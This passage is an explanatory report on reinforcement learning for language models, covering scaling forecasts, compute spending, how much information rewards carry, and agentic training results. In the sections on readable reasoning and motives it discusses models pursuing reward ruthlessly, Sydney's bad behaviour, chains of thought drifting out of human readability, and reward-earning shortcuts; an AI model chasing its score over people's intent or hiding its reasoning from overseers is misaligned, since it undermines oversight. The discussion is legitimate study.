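In this example, the doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 hours adds 9 points, and the next doubling adds only 4.

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula on an 8-billion-parameter model learning maths. They fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted the model's accuracy on new problems from the same collection at 100,000 hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute in maths, but less reliable in coding and planning. These tests give little support to forecasts at ten or a hundred times the compute.

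The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. Many other choices changed only how fast the model approached it. A plateau in one RL run therefore doesn't prove that the base model has reached its limit.

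RL also achieves more when it starts from a better model. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. In the chess study, the estimated ceiling for models with 20 million parameters ranged from 12 to 47 per cent, and models with lower pre-training loss had higher ceilings.

### The price of further gains

RL seems to need a larger proportional increase in compute than thinking for longer does to raise accuracy by the same amount. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses a later version of OpenAI's o1 charts that shows relative amounts of compute. Accuracy on AIME rose from about 20 to 80 per cent when the model used 100 times more compute to answer, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times more RL compute. Since the RL line is about half as steep, Ord estimates that RL would need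 10,000 times more compute to go from 20 to 80 per cent.

That number is only approximate. A gain of 33 points for every hundredfold increase would put it nearer 4,300. OpenAI's chart for o1 and its successor o3 shows a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which implies about 7,400.

Early increases in RL were cheap because RL started as a tiny part of the total cost of training. If RL costs 1 per cent as much as pre-training, ten times more RL raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded in November 2025 that one or two more jumps might be affordable, but that cheap growth in RL was nearly over.

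Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer answers account for much of the benefit of RL, but objects that Ord's estimate rests on a few points read from charts. It also points out that better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with their method as with GRPO. If a similar improvement doubled the slope of OpenAI's curve, a gain that needed 10,000 times more compute would need only 100 times more. The training runs in that comparison were much smaller than those for o1 or o3, so the size of any improvement at the leading laboratories is unknown.

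### How much compute laboratories spend on RL

A few developers have disclosed how much RL they used for particular models, but estimates for the leading laboratories remain partly guesswork. In the most detailed recent example, Lambert's lecture reports that Reflection AI pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 processors for just under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 of the same type for four weeks, generating more than 100 million attempts. RL therefore used at least 1.7 times as much processor time as pre-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, disclosed using 20 times more RL for Composer 1.5 than for the previous version, on the same base model.

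| Model or company | RL compared with pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of the compute | Published training figures, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
| Grok 4, from xAI | Roughly equal | Chart at the model's launch, as read by Ord |
| Composer 1.5 | More compute than pre-training | Company disclosure, reported by Digital Applied |
| Beam | At least 1.7 times the processor time | Company disclosure, cited by Lambert |
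| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, late 2025 | Not yet equal, but probably close | Ord's guess |
| Large models in general, late 2026 | More compute than pre-training | Lambert's judgement |

The SemiAnalysis projection of 55 per cent for Anthropic and OpenAI is consistent with this, but it covers the companies' combined computing rather than the training of one model.

Processor time can also overstate the amount of calculation in RL, because RL involves generating text, which processors do less efficiently. In a separate estimate of training costs, Epoch AI assumed that processors achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their maximum speed during pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent during RL. If the midpoints of those ranges applied to Beam, RL would account for about 46 per cent of the calculation, compared with 63 per cent of the processor time.

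The trend in these figures matches the chess study, in which the best share for RL rose with the budget, but the shares themselves are harder to compare. The chess models learned one narrow task, and those in the runs behind the formula had at most 680 million parameters. Companies now train models on many kinds of work and can reuse one pre-trained model for several rounds of RL. They also divide their spending without knowing the best split, so a large share for RL shows what they expect from it rather than what it has delivered.

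## How much a reward can teach, measured in information

The leading companies now devote a large share of their training compute to RL, yet a model gets far less information from an hour of RL than from an hour of pre-training. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, whereas in RL with a pass-or-fail reward it may write a million tokens before getting a single result. Toby Ord and the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel have both argued that RL therefore teaches little per unit of compute. In July 2026 Steven Byrnes went further and concluded that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute these conclusions, because a little information can make a large difference if it concerns the right thing.

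### One verdict per attempt

In information theory, the less likely an outcome seemed beforehand, the more information it provides. An outcome with probability p provides −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin toss provides one bit and a one-in-1,024 event provides ten.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord applies this to training. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model that knows nothing can learn from a token. Once the model has learned how common each token is, that maximum falls to about 11 bits. For most of pre-training, the model can predict the next token fairly well from context, which leaves about 3 bits to learn. As a check, Ord assumes GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, which gives it roughly 3 bits of storage per token.

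A pass-or-fail verdict carries less. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information per rollout is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The average information from a pass/fail reward peaks at one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. When the model nearly always fails, another failure is expected and so provides almost no information. The last column of the table below assumes rollouts of a million tokens.

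| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Rollouts for one bit | Tokens for one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 million |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 | 2 million |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 | 12 million |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 680 | 680 million |

Ord assumes that the maths problems used to train the first reasoning models took 10,000 tokens or more. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 model could complete half the time, Ord roughly guesses a million tokens. These longer tasks therefore yield at most a millionth of a bit per token, compared with about 3 bits in pre-training.

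Patel separates the problem into the number of attempts per unit of compute, which long rollouts reduce, and the information in each attempt, which low success rates reduce. Suppose an answer is only one token long, and the model gives the right token a probability of one in 100,000. Showing the model the answer conveys 16.6 bits, while telling it whether its own guess was right conveys 0.0002 bits on average.

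Patel also argues that a model would spend most of its training at these low success rates, because each tenfold improvement takes about as much compute as the last. Readers objected that the known regularities concern the loss rather than the success rate, and that going from 90 to 99 per cent may take as much compute as reaching 90. They also corrected a comparison in which RL seemed to convey more information than imitation at success rates above 50 per cent. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, showing it the right answer conveys 1.49 bits on average, while telling it whether its guess was right conveys 0.91. Seeing the right answer also shows whether the guess was right, so the verdict alone can never convey more.

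Rewards supply far less information over a whole training run than text does in pre-training. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts one bit per attempt, which gives 320,000 bits for a run with 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the same count gives 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. By comparison, the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pre-train the larger Olmo 3 model would supply about 16 trillion bits at 3 bits each.

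### What the count leaves open

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord points out that a model may not absorb all the information available. Much of what it does absorb from text has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

Developers can also raise the limit on how much information RL rewards carry. A score with many levels carries more than a pass or a fail, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of it. Rewards for separate steps, like those in the arithmetic word problems, carry still more. Some of what laboratories call RL may also not be pure RL. A person could give a model hints until it solves a problem, and the developers could then remove the hints and train the model on the solution. The model would then learn from the person's knowledge as well as from the reward.

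Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that accuracy rises slowly with RL compute, but a low information rate alone does not explain this. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pre-training to convey the same information, its curve would start later but could be just as steep. The curve becomes flatter only if the information rate keeps falling, which happens when rollouts get longer during training, as they did for R1-Zero. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope. Ord accepted that the information argument could account for only part of the difference he had measured.

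Ord thinks RL succeeds because it trades breadth for depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose to test, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even their developers. Ord expects RL to produce fewer such surprises, and benchmark gains to be weaker evidence about skills the training left out.

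### The case that imitation does most of the work

Byrnes thinks RL matters a great deal, but pre-training and supervised fine-tuning matter far more. He estimates that even if RL took half of the training compute, it might supply only about 0.01 per cent of the information a model gains.

He also uses a measure that starts from results, called bits of selection. It counts how many times training doubles a model's chance of completing a task:

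bits of selection = log₂ (chance after training / chance before)

In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, imitation raises the chance of success from one in 10^100 to one in 1,000, and RL then raises it to 90 per cent. Imitation supplies 322 bits of selection and RL about 10. Byrnes grants that the last 10 bits turn a model that almost always fails into one that people can use.

The share that RL supplies depends on the task. In the earlier example of a 20-step problem, RL raised the success rate on each step from 10 to 95 per cent, which comes to 65 bits of selection. Byrnes answers that a longer task is also much harder for a network with random parameters, so imitation still supplies the larger share. But the bits of selection can exceed the amount of information the model had to learn. If all 20 steps depend on one habit, such as checking each result before moving on, a small amount of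 information about that habit improves every step.

Byrnes supports the case with several experiments on open models. They include Yue and colleagues' tests with many attempts per problem, the early power sampling results, and the steering experiments, all discussed above. In another experiment, researchers made many versions of a model by randomly changing its parameters, and a majority vote among them came close to RL's results.

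Byrnes warns against relying heavily on any of this, because the models were small and the training methods are now old. Later work has weakened some of it, including the case for power sampling. A majority vote also uses many answers where an RL model may need only one. Byrnes is open to ProRL's claim that long training finds new kinds of solution, but thinks it is unproven.

Byrnes thinks the laboratories' spending supports the same conclusion, because they still buy text for models to imitate, especially reasoning written by experts. But the published totals for data spending do not separate such text from RL tasks.

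### What readable reasoning reveals

Another part of the case is that people can still mostly follow the chains of thought of current models, though the reasoning can be odd. Imitating human text produces readable reasoning, but a reward for the final answer does nothing to keep it readable. Byrnes argues that if RL had thoroughly remade a model, its reasoning might look like a string of unrelated words from several languages. RL has therefore probably changed current models much less than imitation did.

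Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, reasons from the same connection in the opposite direction. Because models get most of their abilities from imitation, Shah expects their reasoning to remain readable for some time, unless training methods change significantly.

Readable text is weak evidence about what happens inside a model. A transformer has to carry its intermediate results forward as text, and ordinary language may be a good way to do that. RL could change how a model chooses its next step while the step still reads as plain English. Developers also often fine-tune a model on readable reasoning before RL, and some add a KL penalty that discourages it from drifting far from that starting point.

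Byrnes replies that he is ruling out only a complete transformation. A teenager taking a first number theory course could not read the notes they would write after many years of advanced study. RL has not produced a change on that scale, even though self-play took AlphaZero past centuries of human play within days.

### Which subjects, and whose motives

Models should do best on subjects where people have already written down useful concepts and examples if their ability comes mostly from imitation, and where a program can check the result if it comes mostly from RL. Byrnes thinks that imitation and RL both matter and that models are strongest where both conditions hold. Software debugging is an example, because a model can draw on a huge amount of human code and discussion and can also run the program to see whether a fix works.

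He is less sure that having a program to check the answers would be enough for a model to master a subject far from anything people have thought about. In July 2026 he wrote that he had seen no demonstration of this. Mathematicians had been able to understand an AI-generated result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, using ideas they already had. By this standard, solving a famous problem does not by itself show that RL has built a new body of knowledge, because a model may solve it with existing concepts.

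Byrnes draws a more worrying conclusion about motives. Because RL strengthens whatever earns a high score, he expects abilities built by RL to come with a ruthless pursuit of the score. Imitation produces behaviour within the human range, including human faults. His example is Sydney, the Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved badly but in a recognisably human way. By his account, Microsoft trained it without RL. He thinks today's models get some decency from imitation and that more RL dilutes it. He does not know how fast, but considers it a bad sign that a fairly small contribution from RL already causes visible problems.

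Critics answered that we learn little about a model's motives by counting information. Most of what a model learns from text consists of facts such as which pastry a bakery is famous for, which have no bearing on whether the model is safe. Its goals might take very little information to describe, so RL could change them while leaving almost all of its knowledge intact. Byrnes called this view reasonable overall but added that pre-training also shapes goals. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has learned a pattern that could guide real actions once it can use tools.

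### Few bits, all about the task

Two days after Byrnes, the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge published an explanation of how RL can work so well with so little information. RL often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, whereas ten steps of pre-training do almost nothing. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it a signal on every token but usually works less well than RL.

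Millidge argues that RL has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than pre-training because the two methods provide information about different things. Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting every word, including the many that don't affect whether a solution works, while a pass-or-fail reward depends only on whether it works. Pre-training may therefore contain all the information needed for a task, but mixed with so much else that the model cannot pick it out.

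A single verdict is still noisy, so the advantage appears only over many attempts. Noise is one possible reason that imitating successes works less well. Another, suggested by the letter-rewriting experiment, is that imitation loses what GRPO learns from failures.

The same account explains why RL needs a strong base model. A few targeted bits of information can correct a model that can almost do a task, but they cannot teach it English. Mid-training leaves fewer corrections for RL to make. Older game-playing systems needed enormous amounts of practice because they had to learn everything from reward. Millidge also expects RL's gains to be uneven, since the signal is strong for the tasks chosen for training and absent for the rest.

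### Fitting the gain into 26 bytes

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a change to a model could be and still produce the gain from RL. Its method, TinyLoRA, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds a few fixed patterns, built partly from random numbers. Training sets only how much of each pattern to add.

RL raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83 per cent. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95 per cent and fine-tuning 84. Fine-tuning needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. The RL run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so it provided up to 90,000 bits of reward, while the 13 numbers could store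 at most 208 bits.

Much like Millidge, Morris and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes the model store every feature of a worked solution because the solution does not indicate which ones matter. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, because the fine-tuned model learned from solutions it had not written. They note that training it on its own outputs might have produced different results.

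The GSM8K result may also depend heavily on how the problems were presented. The paper reports another set-up in which the same model scored 88.2 per cent before any training. Results on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 numbers with RL on difficult MATH problems raised the average score on six benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent. Training 196 numbers raised it to 53.2, and training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2. But Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, perhaps because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems.

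Thinking Machines had already found that RL can work with few trainable parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to each layer, and matched the results of training the whole model even with the smallest add-ons. For Llama-3.1-8B, these still have 3 million parameters in total, almost ten times the number of reward bits in their run on MATH.

A small change also cannot store many memorised answers, which makes it possible to guarantee how well a model will do on new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved such a guarantee. Leaving out some smaller terms, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is very unlikely to fall below training accuracy by more than

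√(0.35 × bits in the change / number of training problems)

For a change of 2 kilobytes, or 16,000 bits, and 500,000 problems, the formula gives a maximum fall of about 0.1, or 10 percentage points. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Bridgewater AIA Labs, 2026) reports that the smallest ordinary LoRA add-on for its 4-billion-parameter Qwen model is more than 500 times larger than that change. At that size, the formula would allow a fall of more than 100 points, so it would guarantee nothing.

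Zhu and colleagues reached the small size by training a larger add-on with RL and then distilling it into a tiny one. The tiny version kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance in maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and was on average 14,796 times more compressible. Running RL directly on the tiny version lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 15 per cent on average. The larger add-on therefore made the change easier to find, even though the finished change could be described with little information.

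All these sizes assume that the reader of the 26 bytes already has the base model. The bytes would be useless with a network of random parameters.

### Why checking can be worth more than examples

It is still strange that RL ever beats imitation when both start from the same human data. In RLHF, the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the choices it was trained on, and the language model's own attempts add none. Learning directly from those choices, as DPO does, should therefore work at least as well.

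*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that the two routes lead to the same result under ideal conditions. The proof assumes perfect training and a reward model that can represent exactly the same set of preferences as the language model. In practice the longer route did better. In the paper's experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model learned to write summaries, and a GPT-4o judge compared them with summaries by people. The model won 49.7 per cent of comparisons after DPO on the original choices and 52.2 per cent after a second pass. When it instead wrote new summaries for a reward model to rank, and trained on those rankings, it won 59.3 per cent without any further human data.

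The explanation that held up in the paper's tests is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but finding the two factors from 8,051 takes much more work. If a good checker is simpler than a good writer, a model can learn the checker from fewer examples. RL then has to consider only the ways of writing that the checker would rate highly, a much smaller set than all possible ways of writing.

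This predicts that RL's advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as producing, and two experiments supported the prediction. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the win rate was 21.9 per cent with DPO alone and 23.2 per cent after the extra round. In the second, the score depended on how many words a summary shared, in order, with a hidden reference text. A checker would need the reference to score a summary, and a model that had the reference could write it out. The extra round lowered the score slightly, from 0.354 to 0.352.

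The experiments used small models and learned preferences, so they only indirectly support the same explanation for maths and code. But the advantage could be larger in RLVR, because developers supply a ready-made checker. A test suite can reject a faulty program even if the training text contains no correct version, and the reward then provides information that the model could not get by imitating that text.

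### Small in amount, large in effect

Byrnes first wrote that an hour of RL should contribute far less to a model's capabilities than an hour of imitation. After a reader asked why companies would then spend so much on RL, he replaced this with the weaker claim that RL conveys far less information, which is much easier to defend.

The reader argued that a company should shift compute between pre-training and RL until a little more of either would be equally useful. A company that gives a fifth of its compute to RL presumably expects the last part of that fifth to be as useful as more pre-training. Pre-training has steeply diminishing returns. One commenter estimated that ten times more compute removes only about 11 per cent of the loss that a model could still eliminate. RL can therefore be the better use of additional compute even if pre-training supplied nearly all of the model's knowledge.

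RL can also save human effort, since writing a program to check an answer often takes less work than writing a full solution. Byrnes adds that companies use distillation instead when they can, but a company trying to build the best model has no better model to copy.

Byrnes regards Millidge's account as complementary to his own, and they agree on the amount of information. Imitation can supply nearly all of a model's information while RL supplies a tiny, well-targeted addition that decides whether the model is useful. It therefore doesn't follow that RL must have a minor effect because it conveys few bits, or that pre-training matters less because RL produced the latest gains.

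The amount of information in a reward also doesn't determine whether RL will teach broad skills or narrow tricks. A general method can be very short, and one commenter noted that a complete RL algorithm fits into about 500 lines of code. But Patel suspects that models rarely try general approaches, such as stepping back to consider a problem, and more often try shortcuts that suit one type of problem. Because those shortcuts earn rewards, they would become the model's usual approach. This could explain why a model that excels in programming contests still leaves obvious faults in a large codebase.

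## Why acting over many steps is thought to need reinforcement learning

In an agentic task, a language model takes an action, such as running a command or searching the web, and the environment returns a result. The model then chooses its next action based on the whole history, and repeats this until it stops or runs out of turns. A program then checks the outcome. That single check may have to cover hundreds of actions, so these tasks give RL very little information per token. Even so, many developers consider RL most necessary for these tasks.

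### Drifting away from the examples

One reason is that text rarely records how people do such work. A public code repository contains the repaired program, but usually not the commands the programmer tried or the ideas that failed. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open method for training agents to work in a command-line terminal, notes that real records of terminal work are often scarce or proprietary.

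Small mistakes can also lead to larger ones. According to Understanding AI, a graduate student named Stephane Ross trained a neural network around 2009 to copy his driving in a racing game. Ross drove well, so nearly all the examples showed a car near the middle of the road. When the car drifted slightly to one side, the network had few examples to follow, so it made a larger mistake and the car soon fell off the track. Ross and his adviser, Drew Bagnell, called these compounding errors.

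A calculation shows why recovery matters. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of going off course at each step. If it never recovers, it will spend about 37 of its first 100 steps off course on average. Halving the error rate reduces this to about 22. If the agent keeps the original error rate but has a 50 per cent chance of recovering at each step, it will spend about two steps off course.

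Ross solved this by letting the network drive while he supplied the steering he would have used at each moment, then retraining it on those corrections. After a few laps it stayed on the track. This was still imitation, but it covered situations that the network's own mistakes had created. People cannot correct every mistake a language model might make. With RL, the model encounters the situations its mistakes lead to during its own attempts, and a program scores the results.

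The argument therefore supports training a model on its own attempts more directly than it supports using rewards. A developer who had a stronger model could use it in Ross's place to correct each action.

### One episode, from bug report to reward

Suppose the task is a bug report about a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. The developers prepare an isolated computer with the program's code, and write tests that the model cannot see. A training episode might go like this:

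1. The model lists the files and searches for code that handles dates. The terminal returns three matches.
2. The model writes a short script that reproduces the crash.
3. It edits one file and runs the script again. The crash has gone, but one of the program's existing tests now fails.
4. It corrects the edit, sees the test pass and declares the task finished.
5. A program runs the hidden tests and turns the result into a reward.
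6. Training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. It skips the terminal's output, which the model only read.

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training for a Tencent model with 122 billion parameters. Each training step used 512 tasks with one attempt at each, and running a batch of attempts in the isolated environments took hundreds of hours of computer time. During training, the average attempt grew from about 10 turns to 21.

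With a pass-or-fail reward, most attempts at the harder tasks would have earned nothing. Yang and colleagues instead set the reward to the number of hidden checks passed divided by 20, however many checks the task had. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a long task earned 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 on a short one earned 0.1.

### Deciding which action deserves the credit

GRPO gives a whole attempt one advantage. If a careless last edit breaks the calendar program, training also makes the earlier search that found the bug less likely. Long episodes make this problem worse because they contain more actions that may have helped or hurt, and they take more time and compute to repeat.

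Yang and colleagues had no group of attempts to compare, because the model tried each task only once per step. They therefore used proximal policy optimisation, whose second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from the episode so far:

advantage of an action = final reward − critic's prediction just before the action

Suppose the critic predicts 0.2 at the start and 0.5 once the model has found the bug, but a bad edit then reduces the final reward to 0.1. The actions up to the discovery get an advantage of −0.1, and those immediately after it get −0.4. Training still discourages the useful search, but much less than the edit. This works only if the critic predicts well, and it has to learn to do so from the same scarce rewards.

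Scoring each action separately would help more, but few tasks allow it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, because a program can calculate the exact value of every move. Rewards based on those values made agents better when they had few turns. But on tool-use tasks with no exact scores, two methods of dividing credit more finely did only about as well as GRPO when turns were limited.

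### Knowing the right move and not making it

Language models also act badly in situations where they can work out what to do. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein et al., ICLR 2026) tested this with a simple game. A model sees several coloured buttons, each with a different average payout, and has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. To play well, it has to try all the buttons before settling on one.

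The researchers tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only four on average and the larger two tried about 6.5. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and returned to the best one they had found. The smallest model also tended to repeat its past choices. When one button appeared many times in the record of past presses, it chose that button 96 per cent of the time, even if the button's reward was low. The largest model did so only 14 per cent of the time.

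The researchers then asked the largest model to follow a standard rule for such games. The rule adds a bonus to each button's average payout, with larger bonuses for buttons pressed less often, and picks the button with the highest total. The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of cases but often didn't press it. In 58 per cent of all moves, it did the calculation correctly but then pressed the best button it had already tried. It calculated correctly and pressed the right button in only about 22 per cent of moves.

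During RL, the two smaller models wrote out their reasoning before each press and received the payout as a reward. Both then played better. The share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When its history contained few repeats, it chose the most frequent button 35 per cent of the time, down from 70, but it still chose that button very often after many repeats. In noughts and crosses, its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, and it went from losing almost every game against a very strong program to drawing on average. Without written reasoning, RL barely brought the model up to the level it had reached with reasoning and no training.

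Simpler remedies also worked. Pressing each button once at the start greatly improved play, even without training. Supervised fine-tuning on 32,000 games played by the standard rule brought the smallest model close to the rule's own results, while the RL models remained worse. Imitation was therefore enough when a program that explored well already existed. The case for RL is stronger for tasks such as software repair, which have no such program to copy.

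### Comparing agents on the same tasks

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. One copy imitated expert searches for 200 questions, and another trained with GRPO on the same 200. The table shows how many of the 100 test problems of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

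| Type of problem | Starting model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, without the search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

To answer a question of the last type, for example about the nationality of a film's director, the model has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. With one attempt at each of these questions, the starting model scored 36.3 per cent and the RL model 33.5 per cent. With more attempts, the RL model overtook the starting model, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found in maths.

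However, the RL model solved only five of these questions that the starting model had missed, and missed one that the starting model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The evidence for a difference between RL and imitation is stronger. The RL model solved nine questions that the imitation model missed, and the reverse happened only once. Imitation also made the searches less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, the starting model produced an average of 40 different sequences of searches, the RL model about 45, and the imitation model 15. A more varied set of expert examples might have done less damage.

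Zhu and colleagues also found that RL agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, but only if the agents had enough turns. These are the percentages of tasks that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Task | Before RL, all turns | After RL, all turns | Before RL, a quarter of the turns | After RL, a quarter of the turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 61.6 | 72.4 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
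| Programming | 48.3 | 59.0 | 34.0 | 29.2 |
| Using software tools | 26.4 | 30.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Database queries | 33.5 | 46.0 | 23.1 | 23.1 |

To find out why, the researchers put both versions in identical situations and scored their next actions. The RL version's action was better in only 43 per cent of situations in FrozenLake and 47 per cent in programming. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it was better in about two thirds of situations in both. It then completed 51 per cent of the FrozenLake tasks, compared with 39 per cent for the other version, and 38.5 per cent of the programming tasks, compared with 23 per cent. This supports the argument about drift quite directly, because RL improved recovery from mistakes without improving ordinary moves.

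Training was part of the reason for the low scores with few turns. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during RL, the programming score with a quarter of the turns rose from 29.2 to 38.1 per cent, and the score with all the turns rose slightly.

Other experiments had the opposite result. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that standard RL steadily lowered pass@k in Sudoku, the box-pushing game Sokoban and FrozenLake, while pass@1 rose only slightly. It links this to how unfamiliar the games' text was to the model. The two papers report opposite results for FrozenLake, so the outcome must depend on the model and set-up as well as the task.

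### Scores from open developers

Developers of open agents often test them on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 difficult, automatically checked terminal tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The result in the last row is not directly comparable with the others because different software connected the model to the terminal.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After RL | Source |
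|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.4 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.9 | not used | 5.3 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 15.5 | not used | 24.6 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.5 | not used | 29.6 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 43.6 | not used | 43.9 | Ivison and colleagues |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 43.8 | 49.4 | 64.0 | Yang and colleagues |

RL contributed almost three quarters of the 122-billion-parameter model's total gain. That share is probably a little too high, because Yang and colleagues tested the model every ten steps and reported the best result. For much of the run, the model scored between 55 and 57 per cent, still well above its score after imitation.

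An earlier run with pass-or-fail rewards started from the original model, without an imitation stage, and peaked at 47.2 per cent, below the result of imitation alone. But that run also used different tasks and an untrained critic, so its low score cannot be attributed to skipping imitation.

The 27-billion-parameter model hardly improved, which Ivison and colleagues attribute to its stronger start. On an easier version of the benchmark, its score rose from 74.2 to 77.4 per cent.

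### How much the models had learned already

Alibaba had already post-trained all the models in the table, and their scores before any outside RL differ greatly. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 20.5 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for the slightly smaller Qwen 3 8B from the previous generation. That 19-point difference is about twice what Ivison and colleagues then added with RL, although they gave the older model a shorter token limit.

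Mid-training on records of agents at work could explain much of the difference between generations, but so could Alibaba's own RL. Fine-tuning on existing sets of agent records raised Qwen 3 8B's performance by up to 9 points but lowered Qwen 3.5's by up to 10. This fits the mid-training explanation, since the newer model may already have learned what it could from such records.

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) think pre-training and imitation supply single-turn skills, such as writing a valid search command, while RL shapes habits that span many turns, such as giving up on a failing approach or checking a result before finishing.

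To test this, they tried to predict from an attempt's features whether it would succeed. They scored predictions by the chance that a successful attempt ranks above a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Habits scored 0.74 after RL, up from 0.64 before it, while the presence of particular skills scored about 0.55. These are only correlations. An agent may repeat itself because it is already failing at a task beyond its abilities, in which case the repetition didn't cause the failure.

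### Transfer to new tools and environments

Ashvin Nair, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and now leads model development at Cursor, doubts that RL teaches such general habits. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), a podcast interview, Nair says that RL can make a model the best in the world at its training tasks with fairly little effort, but that the gains don't extend far beyond those tasks. In 2022, Nair would have thought AI was solved if a model won gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, but when models reached that level, most programming jobs still needed people. Nair therefore proposes including economically useful work in the training.

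Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern in small models. They used five environments: online shopping, question answering with a search engine, a text version of Minecraft, household chores and a simple grid world. After RL in one environment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by an average of 41 points in that environment but only 3.4 points in the others.

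The individual results behind the averages varied widely. Training on question answering raised the shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because both tasks require good search queries. Training in the grid world instead lowered it from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the allowed actions at every turn, and the researchers think the model came to depend on that list. Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Training only on the easier shopping tasks raised the score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

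Ivison and colleagues found broader transfer. They trained their 9-billion-parameter model with one harness, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results. Its score on the easier terminal benchmark rose by 16 points with that harness and by 8 to 14 points with three others. The model also solved 55.3 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, up from 46.2 per cent.

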